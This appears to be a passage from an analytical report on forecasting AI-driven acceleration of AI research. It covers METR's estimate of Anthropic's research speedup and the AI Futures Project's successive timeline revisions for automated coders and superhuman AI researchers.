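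Tadepalli doubts the assumption that experiments got no extra compute. METR ruled out faster growth in the compute used to train models, but companies also use compute to test ideas. When AI makes researchers more productive, a company has a strong reason to increase their compute in proportion. If labour and research compute both grow 2.6-fold, algorithms improve 2.6 times as fast, but only 55% of that speedup is due to labour. Applying this 55% to METR's 80% would reduce AI's share to 44%, consistent with Tadepalli's conclusion that it is below half.

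AI arguably caused the extra compute too, since Anthropic would not have added it for slower researchers. That helps explain past progress but matters less for a forecast, because a company can move compute into experiments only until it runs short. After that, the same gain in labour produces less progress. Anthropic agreed to let METR check how it divided its compute between capabilities and safety research, but dropped the check midway. The result might have helped show how much compute the accelerated research was using.

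### Why Anthropic's own figure was below two

In its August 2026 risk report, Anthropic said AI was making its research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2." That factor matters because Anthropic had planned stricter security and monitoring if it exceeded two years' worth of progress in one year. Thezvi recalls that Anthropic's September report on Claude Opus 5.5 put the speedup at 1.5 or more. Six weeks later, METR published its figure of about two.

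The findings are closer than they look. Brinsa reports that the private version of the August report had a central estimate just below two, which Anthropic thought was more likely too high than too low. METR calculated from Anthropic's private figures that one leading indicator implied 1.97. The same evidence can support both a company's conclusion that it has not clearly passed two and an evaluator's best estimate of "about two".

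Infobae reports that METR's index figure is higher than the 1.7 in Anthropic's report on Claude Haiku 5.5 because METR added unreleased models. If the pace is still increasing, an August estimate below two and an October estimate of two could both have been correct when made. However, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) doesn't rely on this explanation. METR thought it plausible that Anthropic's models as of July 15 had already crossed the threshold.

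Anthropic has since moved towards METR's position. According to 80,000 Hours, Anthropic said in a filing for its stock-market listing that it has now passed the threshold, based on both its current pace and what it expects from its next models. Neither finding establishes how much of the pace is due to AI, because the threshold is defined by total progress, which also includes the effects of hiring and compute.

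### Measured against the AI 2027 model

Lifland's corrected formula gives the speedup from AI at every point on the path to a superhuman coder. With his central inputs and a start in March 2025, AI should be making all progress about 1.2 times as fast in October 2026 if growth is exponential, or 1.6 times as fast if it is superexponential.

| AI's effect on all progress, October 2026 | |
|---|---|
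| Lifland's model, exponential growth | 1.2 times |
| Lifland's model, superexponential growth | 1.6 times |
| METR's doubling, 80% due to AI | 1.8 times |
| METR's doubling, less than half due to AI | under 1.5 times |
| Pace of 1.4 times, less than half due to AI | under 1.2 times |

(Calculated. METR's wider range for the pace, 1.3 to 3, gives 1.2 to 2.6 times at 80%.)

METR's central estimate is therefore ahead of both of Lifland's paths, which reach 1.8 in late 2026 (superexponential) and mid-2028 (exponential). But the most cautious estimate, which uses Ord's slope and Tadepalli's share, is no higher than the exponential path. The evidence is strong against any forecast that assumed no speedup before AI could do a month's work alone, but it doesn't yet show which of Lifland's paths the world is on.

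The speedup is also arriving at much shorter horizons than Lifland's model predicted. On its paths, AI speeds up progress by a factor of 1.8 only once the 80% horizon reaches about 80 hours (superexponential) or 500 hours (exponential). Public estimates of the best 80% horizons in 2026 range from about three to nine hours, although Anthropic's unreleased models may do better. If METR is right, AI that needs a person's help every few hours is more useful to researchers than the model's formula implied. Horizons measure what an AI finishes by itself, but most of the gain at Anthropic came from AI assisting people.

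The size of the present speedup affects the forecast date considerably, even if the speedup never increases. At Lifland's doubling time of 4.5 months, the 12.7 doublings that remained to his threshold in May 2026 would take 57 months. A constant speedup of 1.2 shortens this to 48 months, and one of 1.8 shortens it to 32. The disagreement about what happened at Anthropic therefore changes the forecast by 16 months.

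### Whether the loop can sustain itself

A speedup that grows as AI improves could in principle accelerate without limit. Whether it does depends on a race between better AI and harder problems. Take Whitfill and colleagues' equation for algorithms, with Greenblatt's mix of labour and compute as the research input:

growth rate of algorithms ∝ (L^0.55 × E^0.45)^λ / A^β

L is research labour, E is the compute for experiments and A is the quality of the algorithms. Suppose E stays fixed, AI does all the research, and each 1% improvement in algorithms raises useful AI labour by m%. The growth rate is then proportional to A^(0.55mλ − β). Progress accelerates by itself if the exponent is positive, because each improvement brings the next one sooner, but slows down if the exponent is negative, even though AI does all the research.

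With Whitfill and colleagues' value of 0.95 for λ/β, m has to exceed 1.9, which means that doubling the quality of algorithms would have to raise useful AI labour almost fourfold. That is possible, because better algorithms let a company run more copies of an AI and make each copy more capable, but nobody has measured m. The value of 0.95 is a rough guide here because it comes from a model without labour. Adding labour would probably raise λ/β and make the condition easier to meet.

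Observations at Anthropic don't yet test this condition. Compute was growing throughout, people still directed the work, and a year of faster progress could happen whether the exponent is positive or negative. A stronger test would be whether progress keeps accelerating after growth in research compute slows.

### Counting the same speedup twice

Once AI has begun to speed up research, the measured doubling time already reflects some of that speedup. A forecaster who applies the full speedup to that doubling time counts part of it twice.

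Suppose the horizon doubles every four months during a period when AI makes progress 1.5 times as fast. Without AI, each doubling would have taken six months. When the speedup reaches 3, a doubling should take two months. A forecaster who divides the measured four months by 3 gets 1.3 months instead. Over the 12.7 doublings to Lifland's threshold, the waits are 25 months and 17. The correct calculation divides by the increase in the speedup since the measurement, here from 1.5 to 3:

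future doubling time = measured doubling time × (speedup when measured / future speedup)

In April 2025, counting AI's help twice would have made little difference. Lifland and Jurkovic treated 4.5 months as the doubling time at the 2024 pace of progress, and their model started with overall progress 1.05 times as fast as that. If the measured trend already included AI's help, their starting pace was at most 5% too fast.

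METR's January 2026 estimates are also mostly free of this error, because they end with models released in late 2025, just as Anthropic's acceleration began. The doubling time therefore fell from about seven months to three or four largely before AI could have doubled anyone's pace, so research speedup is a poor explanation for the fall. The error could be large for trends fitted to models from late 2026 onwards. If AI was already making progress 1.8 times as fast when a forecaster measured the doubling time, applying a full speedup on top would make every later doubling 1.8 times too fast.

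Forecasters can make the same mistake when they choose the shape of the curve. Suppose the trend bends upward in 2026 because AI is speeding up research. A forecaster who treats the bend as inherent superexponential growth and then adds a research speedup has counted the speedup twice. The error compounds with each further doubling, because the curve extends the bend to horizons where the speedup term is also largest.

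## Which assumptions moved the forecasts between 2025 and 2026

Successive forecasts by the same people are evidence of what their dates depend on, because they have to change something in the forecast to get a new date. The AI Futures Project revised its forecasts four times between December 2025 and November 2026. The first revision moved the dates years later, and the next three moved them earlier.

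| Revision | Milestone and forecaster | Old date | New date | Main changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | Superhuman coder, model with Lifland's inputs | January 2027 | December 2031 | New model, with less research speedup |
| April 2026 | Automated coder, Kokotajlo | Late 2029 | Mid-2028 | Doubling time, required horizon, new data |
| April 2026 | Automated coder, Lifland | Early 2032 | Mid-2030 | Doubling time, new data |
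| August 2026 | Automated coder, Kokotajlo | Mid-2028 | November 2027 | Coding uplift and revenue added |
| August 2026 | Automated coder, Lifland | Mid-2030 | January 2030 | Coding uplift and revenue added |
| November 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher, Kokotajlo | About the end of 2028 | 2027 | METR's report on Anthropic |
| November 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher, Lifland | About 2030 | 2027 | METR's report on Anthropic |

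(The first row compares single runs with central inputs and superexponential growth. The other rows give medians. A superhuman AI researcher can do all of AI research, including deciding what to study, as well as the best people.)

### How the AI Futures Model works

The AI 2027 model extended the time horizon along the calendar, then shortened the wait to allow for research speedup. The December 2025 model instead simulates an AI company as a loop:

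1. Programmers and AI agents together produce the company's coding labour. Coding tasks differ in difficulty, so AIs take over a growing share of them as they improve.
2. Coding labour, compute for experiments and research taste determine how fast the company's software improves. Research taste is skill at choosing directions, selecting experiments and learning from the results. Each improvement is harder to find than the last.
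3. Better software, multiplied by training compute, gives effective compute.
4. More effective compute makes the next AIs better at coding and gives them better research taste, which feeds back into the first two steps.

The model uses the time horizon at only one point in this loop, to estimate how much effective compute an automated coder takes. Nobody can measure that amount, so the forecaster chooses a required horizon, and the model extends METR's trend to find the effective compute at which AIs would reach it. The parameter d determines how much less effective compute each doubling of the horizon takes than the one before. Once the automated coder arrives, the horizon has no further effect on the results.

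AI Futures Project's definition requires automated coders, working alone on 5% of the company's compute, to be as productive as its present human programmers would be without AI. At that point the company still needs people to decide what to try. How long it needs them depends on how much automated coding speeds up research, how good the AIs' research taste already is, and how quickly that taste improves. Compute for experiments limits all of this, because a company that could write code instantly would still have to run its experiments.

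### Why the December dates were later

With Lifland's central inputs, the new model reaches the superhuman coder five years later than the old one. AI Futures Project divides the delay roughly like this:

| Change | Delay |
|---|---|
| AI speeds up research less before the superhuman coder arrives | 2 years |
| Experiments need compute as well as labour | 1 year |
| The company's compute and staff grow more slowly | 1 year |
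| New parameter values, mostly for the time horizon | 1 year |

The forecasters attribute the later dates mainly to better modelling of research automation. Their breakdown supports this if the second row counts as part of research automation, because the first two rows together account for three of the five years. The first row alone accounts for less than half.

Two corrections together explain the two years in the first row. One is for diminishing returns to software research, which the AI 2027 model had not properly taken into account. The other is a smaller speedup from AIs that are not yet superhuman coders. About half of that reduction comes from fixing the interpolation bug, and the rest comes from a less optimistic way of filling in the values between today's AIs and the superhuman coder.

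Only 0.6 years of the five-year delay came from new measurements, which showed that 80% horizons had grown more slowly than Lifland's inputs implied. Both central runs use a superexponential curve, so that assumption, the one critics attacked most, had little to do with the delay. It does affect how large the delay looks, because the old model's exponential run gave a date of September 2028, only three and a quarter years before the new model's date.

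The forecasters' expectations moved less than their model did. In April 2025, Lifland's median for the superhuman coder was 2030 and Kokotajlo's was 2028, both later than the time-horizon method gave. In December, Lifland's median for the automated coder was mid-2032 and Kokotajlo's was late 2029. (The April 2026 update gives Lifland's December median as early 2032.) Comparing these dates directly understates the change by about a year, because the automated coder is an easier milestone. With Lifland's inputs, the new model reaches it in late 2030, about a year before the superhuman coder.

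For his mid-2032 forecast, Lifland also used his judgment to add a year and a half to the model's estimate of late 2030, mainly to allow for mistakes he had not yet found and possible shortages of training data. That addition is nearly as large as his total revision the following April.

### With no change between doublings

When Kokotajlo set d to 1 in December 2025, his date for the automated coder moved from late 2029 to 2034. When he kept d at 1 but used the faster doubling time of recent years, about four months instead of his usual 5.5, the date became 2030.

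Claude Opus 4.5 had an 80% horizon of 27 minutes in November 2025. Kokotajlo required a horizon of three years, or 6,000 working hours, which is 13.7 doublings longer.

| | 5.5 months per doubling | 4 months per doubling |
|---|---|---|
| Each doubling 8% easier (d = 0.92) | 47 months (October 2029) | 34 months (September 2028) |
| No change (d = 1) | 75 months (early 2032) | 55 months (June 2030) |

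(Calculated with effective compute growing steadily and no research speedup. The value of 0.92 is Lifland's median.)

Three of the four dates calculated by hand have a counterpart in Kokotajlo's model runs, and two of those three agree closely. The third, for the slowest path, is early 2032 by hand and 2034 in the model. The model's slower growth in compute and staff probably explains the difference, since it delays later dates the most.

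The table also shows that the two assumptions partly substitute for each other. The superexponential curve brings the forecast forward by 28 months when the doubling time is 5.5 months, but by only 21 months when it is four months, as in the recent fast trend. Even with the four-month doubling time, dropping the curve would delay the forecast by more than the April revision would offset.

### April 2026: a faster trend and a lower requirement

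In December, Kokotajlo thought it more likely than not that progress would slow within a year or two, as reinforcement learning took up most of companies' training compute. He also listed what would change his mind: horizons growing at the same pace or faster, reliable data on coding uplift, and AI revenue that at least quadrupled in 2026. Because he named these tests in advance, his later revisions are more informative than changes explained only afterwards.

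The expected slowdown did not happen. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) added METR's revised task suite and results for Gemini 3, GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6. Kokotajlo cut his estimated doubling time from 5.5 months to 4, and Lifland cut his to 4.5. Kokotajlo also lowered his required horizon from three years to one because Opus 4.6 had impressed him.

The update doesn't divide the movement among these changes, but the hand calculation can do so roughly for Kokotajlo.

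| Change, starting from 27 minutes | With d = 0.92 | With d = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Doubling time from 5.5 months to 4 | 13 months earlier | 21 months earlier |
| Required horizon from three years to one | 3 months earlier | 9 months earlier |
| Both | 15 months earlier | 27 months earlier |

His published median moved by about a year and a half. If he uses a curve like Lifland's, the change in his doubling time explains most of that, and the change in his requirement explains about three months. The new data could explain the rest.

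Lifland's median moved by a similar amount, although the update mentions no change to his requirement. His doubling time fell by 18%, which would shorten a six-year wait by about 13 months. The rest of the shift must come from the newer models' longer horizons, or from inputs and judgments that the update doesn't list.

Kokotajlo had weaker grounds for lowering the requirement than for shortening the doubling time. METR's measurements supported the faster trend, but he lowered the requirement in reaction to one model's abilities. If a forecaster lowers the requirement whenever a model does more than its horizon suggested, a single surprise can shift the date by changing both the starting point and the end point. The real-work data that OpenAI published later in the year are a reason to raise the requirement, because its agents did much worse on researchers' tasks than one would expect from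 their results on METR's suite.

The list of changes doesn't include d, and a few more measurements provide almost no evidence about its value. Yet in the December runs, d affected the date more than anything that changed in April, so an assumption can stay fixed through several revisions and still matter a great deal to the forecast.

Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) also checked the forecast without converting a horizon into a milestone. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, they compared the scenario's quantitative predictions with what had happened and estimated that progress was running at about 65% of the predicted pace. At that pace, the automated coder would arrive in 2028, the year of Kokotajlo's revised median. The estimate depends on the averaging method. Taking the mean of individual predictions instead of categories gives 75%, and taking the median gives 84%.

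### August 2026: replacing the horizon with coding uplift

By August, the forecasters wanted to rely less on the time horizon, for two reasons given in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026). The first is that nobody knows which horizon corresponds to an automated coder, or whether any finite horizon does. The second is that people disagree strongly about how superexponential the trend is. These reasons concern two of the four assumptions behind the original forecast, the required horizon and inherent superexponential growth.

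They added two other ways to estimate when the automated coder would arrive. The one they trust most uses coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up programmers. An uplift of 1 means no help, so they extrapolate the uplift minus 1. In their simplest version this gain grows exponentially, and the wait is

T = D × log2((u1 − 1) / (u0 − 1))

where D is the doubling time of the gain, u0 is today's uplift and u1 is the uplift at which the automated coder arrives. Kokotajlo's medians were 5 months, 2 and 20. The gain has to rise from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings, or 21 months. That gives May 2028.

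| One input changed | Automated coder |
|---|---|
| Kokotajlo's medians | May 2028 |
| Required uplift of 32 instead of 20 | September 2028 |
| Doubling time of 3.5 months instead of 5 | November 2027 |
| Present uplift of 4 instead of 2 | September 2027 |
| Present uplift of 1.04 instead of 2 | Spring 2030 |

(Calculated from the formula, except for the first date, which the forecasters also publish.)

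The required level matters much less here than it does for the time horizon. Using the full AI Futures Model's figure of 32 instead of Kokotajlo's 20 makes the forecast less than four months later. Today's level matters much more. The last two rows use 4, from an Anthropic staff survey in April 2026, and 1.04, which Kokotajlo took from METR's second experiment with programmers as something like a lower bound. They give dates more than two and a half years apart. The forecasters have replaced an uncertain required time horizon with an uncertain current level, which is an improvement because an experiment could measure the current level.

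The forecasters have little reliable data so far on how quickly the gain from AI (uplift minus 1) doubles. Surveys of Anthropic employees gave an uplift of 1.25 in September 2025 and 4 in April 2026, which implies that the gain doubled about every two months. The forecasters lengthened this to 3.5 months because Claude Mythos Preview was ahead of Anthropic's usual trend. However, the two figures may not be comparable, because the first is a median from heavy users of Claude Code and the second is a geometric mean. Kokotajlo chose five months, partly because he deferred to the impressions of Lifland and Ryan Greenblatt.

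The third method extrapolates revenue. So far, the leading company's annual revenue has risen tenfold for every 15 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index. The forecasters extend this relationship and guess how much a company would earn when it first has an automated coder. They expect revenue growth to slow, so they assume five- to sevenfold a year instead of Anthropic's recent tenfold.

In the full model, all three methods gave similar dates, which made Kokotajlo somewhat more confident. The agreement is weaker evidence than three separate forecasts would be, because each method only sets the effective compute that an automated coder needs, and the same model then supplies the growth of compute, staff and research speedup. AI Futures Project acknowledges that the forecasters may also have been subconsciously drawn to inputs that confirmed their views, and that Lifland had seen the results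 of the simple uplift model before he set his own inputs.

The medians moved by only five to seven months in August, and the forecasters did not say which change was responsible. At least one change pushed the other way, making the forecast later. It corrected a form of the double counting described earlier, in which the old code treated today's pace of progress as if AI contributed nothing to it and then added research speedup on top.

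The question had also changed slightly. In earlier forecasts, it was unclear whether the dates allowed for governments or companies slowing AI down. From August, all the forecasters assumed that progress goes as fast as technically feasible. Some had already been assuming this, but for any who had not, the new wording alone would bring the date forward.

### November 2026: a speedup the model had almost ruled out

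METR found that Anthropic's pace of progress had roughly doubled. Based on this finding, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) estimated in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that AI alone was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7. Three months earlier, even the most aggressive version of their model, Kokotajlo's, had given less than a 4% chance of a speedup that large by November.

All the forecasters now expected a superhuman AI researcher in 2027, if nobody deliberately slowed progress. Lifland's median moved by about three years, more than it had moved in April and August combined. The forecasters called METR's report the biggest influence but did not estimate how much of the change it caused.

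They based the new forecast on several methods, none of which needs a required time horizon chosen specifically for the researcher milestone:

| Method | Superhuman AI researcher |
|---|---|
| AI Futures Model, keeping only runs with a speedup of 1.7 in November 2026 | February 2027 |
| Research taste continues to improve at its recent rate | July or September 2027 |
| Gain in research speed per point on the Epoch index keeps increasing | July or December 2027 |
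| Anthropic's figures for the automation of its research continue their trend | Late 2027 |
| Toy model by the researcher Tom Davidson, if a software-only singularity happens | 2027 |
| Self-reported gains in research labour keep growing exponentially | Mid-2028 |

The first method keeps the model's August assumptions and discards the simulated runs that don't match METR's estimate. This shows which combinations of inputs could have produced such a large speedup. But fewer than one run in 25 had come close, so the result depends on the tails of distributions that the forecasters had largely guessed. In the typical remaining run, AIs already matched a median researcher's taste in September 2026. With Kokotajlo's December 2025 settings, they would have reached that level in May 2030.

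In August, Halstead cited independent preliminary results from P-Zero Research in which Claude Opus 5 matched human experts on research-taste tasks with checkable answers. These results make the surviving runs less far-fetched, but much of research taste concerns questions whose answers nobody can check quickly.

The February date also depends on how quickly the speedup grew. When Lifland and colleagues added the requirement that the speedup be 1.2 in May 2026, the filtered model gave later dates. A rise from 1.2 to 1.7 in six months is slower than in most of the runs that reach 1.7 by November.

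The second row shows that the revision doesn't depend entirely on AI speeding up research further. If AIs' research taste keeps improving at its recent pace, it reaches the top human level in 2027. That date assumes the forecasters have correctly judged both the recent pace and AIs' current taste.

METR's uncertainty matters more here than the agreement between the methods. METR's central estimate was a pace of 2, but it would not have been surprised by 1.3. If 80% of the extra speed came from AI, as METR estimated, AI's own effect at the lower pace would be about 1.24. According to thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Greenblatt had expected a speedup of 1.15 to 1.3 this year. The low end of METR's estimate falls within that range, while the central estimate is far above it.

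In the largest revision of 2026, the forecasters identified research speedup as the quantity their model had predicted too low. They looked for the assumption responsible but reached no strong conclusion. It could have been the assumption about the current quality of research taste, the value of coding help, or the limits set by compute for experiments.

The largest move in each direction came mainly from revised estimates of how much AI speeds up AI research. In December 2025, the forecasters lengthened their timelines chiefly because they thought they had overestimated this speedup for the period before AI could do all the coding. In November 2026, they shortened them because the speedup seemed much larger than their new model predicted. On their scorecard for *AI 2027*, the speedup lagged well behind the scenario's other predictions in August, but by November they considered it five months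 ahead of the scenario. AI improved in those three months, but much of the change came from replacing an earlier estimate of the speedup with METR's.

### Forecasters who read the same evidence differently

Thezvi made only minor changes to his forecast after METR's report. He thought the AI companies' statements had already shown that research was speeding up, and that people who revised their dates sharply were correcting an earlier failure to listen. He was also less confident than the AI Futures Project. In a later post, he put the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 a little below 50%, and said that without a deliberate slowdown, he would be surprised if nothing close to one existed by the end of 2028.

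Revisions are an imperfect way to rank assumptions, because how far a forecaster moves depends on the gap between the old assumption and the new evidence as well as on how much the assumption matters. Research speedup could matter as much in thezvi's forecast as in Lifland's, but thezvi had already allowed for more of it.

Tadepalli moved the other way. He largely endorsed METR's findings in an explainer but later became less comfortable with that position. *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027* (Tadepalli, 2026) gives two reasons. The first is that extra compute for experiments could account for much of the acceleration. The second concerns what comes after the superhuman AI researcher. The AI Futures Project gives a 35% to 65% chance that an AI better than top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks will exist before 2028. Tadepalli points out that METR studied only AI research. An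 AI that excels at it might still have to collect data in other fields before it could match the experts there, and METR's report contains no evidence on how long that would take.

This second objection doesn't change the date of the superhuman AI researcher, so part of the apparent disagreement comes from forecasting different milestones. The experiment-compute argument does affect that date, because a forecast that extends the recent pace through 2027 is too early if a company can increase its experiment compute only for a limited time.

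Naam was not persuaded that the dates should move earlier either, because the 80% horizon on OpenAI's internal work had grown slowly. His evidence is a strong objection to forecasts that treat METR's horizon as a measure of real work, but a weaker one to the November revision, which relied mainly on the pace of progress at Anthropic and on research taste. An AI that rarely finishes a long task alone could still save researchers a lot of time.

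Another forecaster brought his dates forward in 2026 partly because horizons differed more between kinds of task than he had expected. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* estimates that the 50% horizon is about 20 times longer on software tasks that are easy and cheap to check than on METR's suite. He had expected it to be four times longer. For randomly chosen tasks inside AI companies, he thinks the horizon is only two or three times shorter than METR's and that the gap is not growing rapidly. Naam's 33-fold gap is for 80% success, which may explain some of the difference between their estimates, but he and Naam also disagree about whether the gap is widening.

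These forecasters' revisions are not independent. They read the same reports and sometimes adopt each other's estimates, as Kokotajlo did with the doubling time of uplift. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) describes the people most worried about these risks as a small world. Most of those who revised their dates in November were also responding to a single report on one company, and the report's most important evidence was redacted. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR and is alarmed by the findings, told the debate's participants that they needed "a far greater quantity and quality of concrete evidence."
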